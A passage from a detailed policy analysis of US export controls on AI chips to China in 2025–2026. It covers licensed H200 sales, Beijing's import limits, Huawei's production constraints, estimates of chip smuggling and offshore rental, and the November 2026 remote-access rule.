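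The total is nearly 20 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a country such as Poland buy under ordinary licences by the end of 2027. It also understates the chips' value for running models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. By that measure, the approved chips were equal to about 1.37 million H100s.

The 50 percent cap, which limited exports of a chip to half the number shipped to American customers, might have blocked some exports that BIS had already approved. To export all 300,000 approved MI325Xs, AMD would have needed to ship 600,000 to American customers, which is a lot for a chip that it announced in October 2024 and began to replace the following June. Nvidia would have needed to ship about 1.16 million H200s to American customers to export all the H200s approved.

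The total of 3.4 million chips requested is an unreliable measure of Chinese demand. Buyers who expect officials to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need, and more than one seller can apply to supply the same customer. Still, the total suggests that Chinese companies would have bought far more American chips if both governments had let them.

### Beijing's quota

The licences were of no use to their holders in the first half of 2026. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May about ten Chinese companies had US approval, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that Beijing had told them to wait. Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its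 chip industry and avoid dependence on the United States, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*.

Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) puts the possible total at less than 200,000 and attributes the change to soaring demand for AI processors. It compares this total with a single data centre, which can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips. 200,000 H200s would have 22 percent of the combined TPP of 400,000 B200s.

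According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while domestic chipmakers caught up. A Shanghai export-control lawyer thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

Deliveries began slowly. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped a "very small quantity" of H200s to China, which he called trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August ByteDance and Tencent received H200s under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of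 its American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

That condition was hard to meet under the American rule, because BIS would consider exports to China and Macau but still refused by default to license sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. On paper, only Macau and Hong Kong clearly satisfied both governments' requirements.

### Nvidia's exit

If an H200 cost about $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter ending 25 October 2026 amounted to about 80,000 chips, or about 14 percent of the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved. A 25 percent tariff on the full $2.4 billion would have raised $600 million.

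On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the previous week, announced that the shipments had stopped. Reuters reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia included no further licensed sales in its forecast.

Nvidia may have stopped because it had sold all that Beijing would allow, or because it wanted to reduce political risk. BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before Kress's announcement, but that rule did not withdraw the H200 licences. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security, export controls and trade. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

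### Did the sales cost Huawei anything?

Because Beijing screened imports, buyers were unlikely to take American chips in place of Huawei's. A company that could have used a Chinese chip for the same work had a weak case for importing an H200, so most of the imports probably met needs that Chinese chipmakers could not. The imports gave China more computing power while taking few sales from Huawei, as opponents of the exports had predicted.

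This does not refute David Sacks's claim that unrestricted sales would take orders from Huawei, because Chinese companies never had the chance to choose freely between American chips and Huawei's. But he was arguing for a policy, and that policy depends on Beijing accepting the chips, which an American licence cannot make it do. Beijing rejected the H20, left H200 buyers waiting for months, and then let in chips in numbers it could control.

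The market-share argument had its best chance in software, where H200s might have kept engineers at ByteDance and Tencent on Nvidia's platform. But the main deliveries lasted only about three months, and companies had little reason to abandon their work on Chinese chips for so short a supply, especially after Washington had stopped H20 sales and then allowed them again.

Uncertainty about American supply would have been a problem even without Beijing's restrictions. Between April 2025 and November 2026, a Chinese buyer could not count on being able to buy the same American chip for two consecutive quarters. If the aim was to keep customers dependent on American technology, Washington needed to allow steady sales. That would have meant giving up the option to cut China off, which is the main attraction of export controls.

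The results also give limited support to critics' warnings that H200 sales would greatly accelerate Chinese AI. About 80,000 chips is too few to do that for a whole country, though it would be a large number for a single company. In processing speed, 80,000 H200s would match 39 clusters like the one DeepSeek used to train V3.

### The administration's defence

Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that the White House argued the H200 chips were generations behind the latest technology. This was an exaggeration at the time, because the H200 was Nvidia's best chip until Blackwell replaced it in late 2024, and Blackwell's successor, Rubin, was not due until the second half of 2026.

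After the committee published the records, BIS said that several agencies took part in the decisions and that Congress received information on denials as well as approvals. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought an approval rate of about one chip in four showed that BIS was not letting everything through, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Rasgon also called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the market.

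The low shipments are a poor defence of the licensing policy, because it was mostly Beijing that kept the chips out. BIS was willing to let China buy nearly 880,000 chips. If Chinese officials had admitted them all, deliveries would have been about eleven times the 80,000 estimated for Nvidia's third quarter.

### Objections in Congress

Members of both parties objected to the sales. In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, asked Kessler to explain the decision, according to *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* (Yang, 2025). In a letter to Lutnick that month, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that controls on chipmaking tools and memory were what had kept China from producing advanced chips at scale. On that view, competition from Nvidia was unnecessary. At a hearing in January, former deputy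 national security adviser Matt Pottinger said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (The Star, 2026).

Later criticism concerned the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, together received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. McGuire said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. But the Pentagon added some of the companies only after BIS had approved their licences. It added Alibaba in June, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a hawkish Washington think tank. Without Alibaba, the share falls to 22 percent.

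Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to two other companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix. He called them suspected "smuggling fronts", and the New York Times had reported that their offices were empty. The committee also found that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as low, so the ratings could not help officials decide which sales to examine more closely.

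Meeks thought BIS had become too lenient in general. In July he pointed out that BIS had not added any Chinese companies to an export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

### The bills

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would have Congress review chip sales to adversaries as it reviews arms sales. He introduced it on 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is exported, and would give lawmakers 30 days to respond, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). The version the committee approved in January would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales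 After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the bill despite White House opposition. The Blackwell ban would bind the administration directly, but the review procedure might do less than its supporters hope. To stop an arms sale, Congress must pass a resolution that the president can veto, and it has never blocked one this way. A similar procedure for chips would give lawmakers earlier information and a public vote, but a determined president could still approve the sale. Forkast described the bill as still advancing in July 2026.

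The GAIN AI Act would require chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. BIS's January rule adopted part of this idea, requiring exporters to certify that their exports would not disrupt American orders. Because this condition is set by regulation rather than statute, BIS can remove it without an act of Congress.

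In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another group of export control bills with bipartisan support. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026), the bills were meant to close loopholes that gave China access to American technology, including Nvidia's chips, and members expected objections from the White House and industry.

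## What limits China's production of AI chips

In 2026 Chinese companies wanted more AI chips than Chinese factories could make. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei raised the quoted price of its most advanced chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Higher memory costs explain much of the increase, but Huawei would have had trouble passing them on if it had unsold chips. Iluvatar CoreX, one of ByteDance's smaller suppliers, sent ByteDance chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference that supply could not keep up with demand.

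So factory capacity, not demand, limited Chinese output in 2026. But an AI chip goes through several factories, and the slowest step sets the total. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, contains two processor dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

chips built = the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and packaging capacity

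With 4 million dies and 8 million memory stacks, Huawei could build at most 1 million chips before running out of memory, leaving 2 million dies unused. Jensen Huang says China has both idle chip factories and plenty of AI chips, but a memory shortage could make the second claim false even if the first is true.

### Lithography and the controls on tools

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an extreme ultraviolet machine. SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which cannot print the finest patterns in one pass. Its engineers split each of these patterns into several coarser ones and print them one after another, a method called multipatterning. Every extra pass takes machine time and can introduce errors.

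Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's density to remain about half of TSMC's through 2030.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes two US licensing rules for chipmaking tools. Exporters need a licence to send machines useful only for advanced chips anywhere in China. Many other machines can make both old and new chips, and these need a licence only if they are going to an advanced factory or a restricted company, so sellers have to know how the buyer will use them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes an advanced SMIC factory joined to an older one by an overhead track that carried wafers between them. A toolmaker could supply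 the older factory while its machines helped make chips for the advanced one.

In December 2024 BIS told exporters to treat such connections as a warning sign. It also restricted more tools, including some for multipatterning and for making HBM. It extended the foreign direct product rule so that a foreign-made tool could fall under US law if it contained a single chip made with American equipment, as almost every tool does. BIS exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands because both governments had their own controls. South Korea did not get an exemption, so the rule applies directly to its toolmakers.

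Allied controls are narrower than American ones and often come later. The Dutch agreed in 2023 to restrict DUV machines from ASML's NXT:2000i upwards. But Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and colleagues note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that the older NXT:1980 can also make 7-nanometre chips and that ASML could still sell it to some SMIC sites. They found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile tools.

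### Yield, and the dies from Taiwan

Random defects ruin some of the dies on every wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. A simple model of this is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI's example is a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with an assumed yield of 70 percent. The table applies the defect rate implied by that yield to larger dies.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
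|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950, each of two dies | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two dies | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

By reducing the die from 665 to 400 square millimetres, Huawei would double the yield and fit about two thirds more dies on each wafer. It would get more than three times as many working dies per wafer, but each would be less powerful. The Ascend 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire thinks this may mean that SMIC is struggling, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier dies.

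TSMC made many of Huawei's Ascend dies. Huawei evaded US controls through an intermediary and obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months. They thought SMIC could replace TSMC's supply, because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity.

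Huawei also has to compete for that capacity. Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, needs SMIC to give it a larger share to meet its 2026 target, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is now the tightest limit. Each stack consists of eight or more ordinary memory dies, known as DRAM, connected by tiny vertical wires.

Until the end of 2024, Chinese companies could buy advanced HBM from abroad, mostly from Samsung. The rule BIS announced on 2 December that year classifies the memory by its bandwidth density:

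memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

CSIS explains that US officials deny licenses by default for exports to China of memory with a bandwidth density above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM2E, the enhanced second generation of high-bandwidth memory, delivers 460 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 4.2. Companies can still export the less advanced HBM2 to China, but not for use in AI chips. The foreign direct product rule requires Samsung and SK Hynix to comply with these restrictions.

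Companies had until 31 December to comply, and Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in the few weeks before then. China's total stockpile reached 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

China's main hope for making its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the memory maker CXMT. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70 percent of those survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead, because a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits and the worldwide memory shortage has made it more profitable than CXMT's HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel expect CXMT to use only about 30,000 of its 350,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end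 of 2026. Part of China's HBM shortage therefore results from a business decision that Beijing could reverse, and they expect government pressure to help raise the number to 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Huawei has adapted to the shortage of HBM by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR uses slower memory, which CXMT can probably make in quantity, and handles the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the user's text. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth than producing the answer. The 950DT uses HBM and handles that second stage.

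Huawei says it has its own HBM technology but has not said who manufactures it. In November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026) cites reports from the same month that Huawei had told customers its next flagship would mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

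The shortage also makes Huawei's chips less competitive on price. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, assuming a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. At the price Reuters reported, the B300 does more than six times as much.

### Packaging

Packaging, which joins the dies and memory into one unit, is a relative strength for China. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done this work for foreign chipmakers for decades, and US controls do not cover many of the tools used for it.

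Yield will matter more in the next few years. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950, but SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and one mistake can then waste more silicon and memory. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies in its AI chips from 2030. At the defect rate in the table, only about 1 percent of stacks made from two untested 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

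### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2026 output range from about 250,000 chips to 2 million. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips, not counting other models. The table uses Epoch AI's figures to convert each estimate to H100 equivalents, counting a 910C as about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5.

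| Estimate for 2026 | Method | Huawei chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Chinese-made HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| McGuire, median | Public estimates for 2025 plus assumed growth | 1 million | 650,000 |
| McGuire, high | Twice the median | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | All sources of memory, added together | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The estimates differ mainly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory and 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. The last figure is close to Patel and colleagues' entire estimate, so the two sources agree on how few chips Chinese HBM could support. Patel and colleagues left out smuggling and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but they underestimated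 Huawei's willingness to use it.

Estimates of 2025 production also differ. The Commerce Department put China's output at 200,000 chips, while Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI both estimate about 800,000 for Huawei. McGuire attributes a 2025 estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 to SemiAnalysis, but SemiAnalysis's September 2025 report gives 805,000 for 2025 and about 300,000 for 2026. His "aggressive" assumption of 800,000 for 2025 was therefore in line with SemiAnalysis's estimate.

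All of these numbers are small compared with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's expected output is less than 4 percent of that, or at most 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 1.15 million H100s, or 5 to 6 percent of Nvidia's output. The real performance of Huawei's chips is probably lower because its software is less mature.

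Other Chinese companies add little to the total. Cambricon aimed to ship about 500,000 chips in 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce. Even if each one matched an Ascend 950, they would add only the equivalent of 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei supplies about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power, which implies a national total of 1.1 million H100 equivalents. The American chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would have nearly doubled that total.

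Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to be enough for Huawei to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. By then, the weakness of Huawei's processors will account for more of the gap. Even with very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

### A growing share of the market

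Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market has risen quickly, though the available figures cover slightly different markets. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95 percent of the market in 2022, leaving at most 5 percent for domestic suppliers. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would take about half of the high-end market in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. By June 2026, Huawei and Cambricon looked set to dominate the AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

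Like Nvidia's falling share, a rising domestic share does not necessarily mean more Chinese chips, because a drop in imports would have the same effect. But TrendForce also expected the whole market to grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, so domestic companies would have to sell over 60 percent more just to keep their share.

Higher prices can inflate sales figures, and the 950PR cost about a third more in September 2026 than in January. Unit counts can also mislead because chips differ in speed. By Epoch AI's estimates, the number of chips Huawei produced rose by almost 90 percent in 2026, but half of the 2026 total was the slower 950PR. Their combined computing power grew by only about 50 percent, assuming the mix of chips that Patel and colleagues gave for 2025.

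### The gap between Chinese and American models

The shortage affects Chinese developers. DeepSeek, which calls computing power its main constraint, served its R1 model slowly in 2025 to save capacity. ByteDance planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. TechNode (2025) attributes the decision to the loss of H20 supplies and the rapid growth in use of ByteDance's AI services.

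Yet at the end of 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best publicly available American ones by only months. This comparison leaves out models that American companies keep for internal use, so the full gap may be larger. Still, the gap is much smaller than a 25-fold difference in chip production might suggest.

Efficiency is one explanation for how DeepSeek got so far with so few chips. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming six operations per token for each parameter used. Using every parameter each time would have taken 18 times as many. DeepSeek reported that the training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on its 2,048 H800s, not counting earlier experiments. But it also published its methods, so American companies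 could apply them to far more chips, and efficiency does not explain why these better-equipped competitors did not pull further ahead.

Besides the chips China makes each year, its developers use American chips from earlier years, and some rent or smuggle newer ones. They can also learn from published research and from the outputs of American models. In the US, several competing companies split the country's computing power and use much of it to serve customers, so the gap between an American and a Chinese training run is smaller than the gap in national chip output.

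The gap between American and Chinese AI developers may grow with time. If old Nvidia chips have kept Chinese developers close, those developers should fall further behind as the chips age and Americans train on newer ones. If efficiency and imitation matter more, the gap should stay about the same. In early 2025, CSIS called it "unrealistic" to hope for an American lead of more than a year or two, even with very aggressive controls (Fortune, 2025).

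Switching to Chinese chips has slowed DeepSeek down. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. The Deep Dive's *Huawei Eyes $12 Billion in AI Chip Revenue* reports that V4 came out months late because DeepSeek had rewritten it for Huawei and Cambricon chips. DeepSeek has since reportedly ordered 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

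### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Huang and others argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. The growth in state funding is limited evidence for this. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. If the third round had also grown by 47 percent, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, roughly 44 billion less than it did.

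Two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend. Local governments also spent heavily. The city of Hefei helped found CXMT in 2016 and paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase of CXMT's factory. State investors kept backing the company through nearly a decade of losses, according to Wang and colleagues.

The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the Chinese government's. ByteDance turned to Huawei after losing access to Nvidia's H20. Huawei's spending on chipmaking tools rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

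Comparing the years before and after October 2022 cannot isolate the effect of that month's export controls. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and had lost access to TSMC in 2020, so US restrictions already applied in the earlier period. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the AI boom that followed would have increased Chinese demand for chips under any policy. SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips, which are sometimes cited as a response to the October controls, were on sale by July 2022.

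Restrictions on finished chips gave Huawei customers, but restrictions on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made it harder for Huawei to supply them. Patel and colleagues, who favour stricter controls, estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese HBM. They reached the higher figure by assuming that Huawei could have paired all of SMIC's advanced capacity with memory, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But even a much smaller effect would mean that the controls held back Chinese production while strengthening the motive to expand it. If the United States relaxed the limits on HBM now, Huawei would have both the customers it gained from the chip controls and the memory to supply them.

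## Controlling who uses American chips abroad

Chinese developers use far more American computing power than Nvidia has sold them under licence. Smugglers bring some of the chips into China. Foreign data centres rent others to Chinese customers, which US export rules allowed until November 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). If both estimates are right, smuggling and renting supplied around 1.3 million H100 equivalents, or sixteen times the 80,000 or so H200s that Nvidia sold China in the quarter to October 2026.

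A ban on shipments to China does not by itself stop smuggling or the rental of chips in other countries. Smuggled chips leave the factory with a permitted address on the paperwork, and rented chips never go to China.

### Chips diverted into China

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks legal. A company in a permitted country buys the chips, which then pass through one or more other companies to a buyer in China. Chinese law does not forbid selling them there, so brokers and shops trade them fairly openly.

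Trade records show only a small part of this diversion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In a single case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to one intermediary, although the indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China.

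The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, equal to about 282,000 H100s. It reduces that figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then divides it by the share of smuggling that investigators detect, for which its middle guess is 25 percent. The result is about 530,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

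On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, it estimates 700,000 H100 equivalents for the two years. Combining the two methods gives 660,000.

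| Estimate | Period | Method | Middle estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Sellers × sales per seller | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | CNAS figure projected forward | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | Alleged cases and Chinese sellers, combined | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

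These estimates share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its market model from the CNAS study, which Grunewald co-wrote. The detection rate is also close to a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and lowering it from 25 to 10 percent would multiply the export-side total by two and a half.

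SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), which reports that the firm's own data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which allows one kilowatt per chip, about what a B200 draws alone. Including its share of the server and network, a Blackwell chip needs about 1.8 kilowatts and an H100 about 1.3. On those assumptions, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.15 million H100s, or 830,000 B200s with the computing power of 1.9 million H100s. The first H100 figure is within Epoch AI's range and the second is above it, but SemiAnalysis published its estimate in November 2026 and may have counted most of another year's smuggling.

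Smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s made up about a third of China's stock of AI compute, which the controls are meant to limit. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is nearly fair from Nvidia's perspective, because the same chips were about 3 percent of the world's stock.

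### Chips rented abroad

Renting was legal because it did not count as an export under US law. The chip stays where it is, and the customer gets only the results. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that a company providing computing capacity over a network exports nothing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

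A Chinese company can use American chips without bringing them to China. It can train a model in Malaysia, for example, and download the finished parameters to Shanghai. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider. ByteDance planned a larger cluster with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, with about 500 systems containing 36,000 B200s, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

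If every chip in these three deals is a B200, together they equal about 121,000 H100s. That is 50% more than Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026. Washington would not let Nvidia sell the B200 to China.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting chips "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import them. The customer doesn't have to use smugglers and gets the manufacturer's support. Rented chips are still less worrying for Washington than smuggled ones, because the provider can cut off the customer.

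### From the address to the customer

American rules have gradually come to depend less on where a chip goes and more on who will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a large step in 2023, when it began requiring licences for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It confirmed this requirement on 31 May 2026. ByteDance therefore could not get around the ban by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips.

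This headquarters test has two weaknesses. It applies to the recipient of a chip, so it did not stop ByteDance from renting chips that others owned. It also does not cover companies with close ties to China that are headquartered elsewhere.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, raised both problems. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald, who describes it as nominally Singaporean with deep ties to China. It may also have diverted some chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Smuggling is alleged but unproven, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China.

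BIS was examining legal chip rentals before the Megaspeed scandal. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had just drawn attention to the practice. On 8 November, Nvidia opened an investigation into Jensen Huang, who had admitted to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The New York Times reported that the US government suspects the executive of being a Chinese spy. Huang resigned that week and had returned by 4 December, according to Nanos and colleagues.

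The government released its rule on remote access within days of the resignation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content, since Wiley Rein describes the rule as "long-awaited" and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told commenters in 2023 that it was considering the problem. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

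### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule took effect without prior public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on it. The rule has one control based on a data centre's customers and another based on the country it is in, and a shipment can need a licence under either or both.

The customer control applies anywhere outside the United States. Anyone who exports a covered chip, re-exports it between foreign countries or transfers it within one needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives companies from Macau or a D:5 country such as China more than 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking questions. Officials will review applications case by case, according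 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). ByteDance therefore has a better chance of renting B200s in Malaysia than of buying them for Shanghai, because US officials still refuse licences for shipments there by default.

The limit allows at most 757 H100s. Newer equipment reaches it with far fewer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, does 180,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 180,000 × 16 = 2,880,000. Four racks total 11,520,000, just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it. In the rental deals described above, INF Tech's chips had about 7 times the permitted TPP, Tencent's 45 times and ByteDance's more than 100 times.

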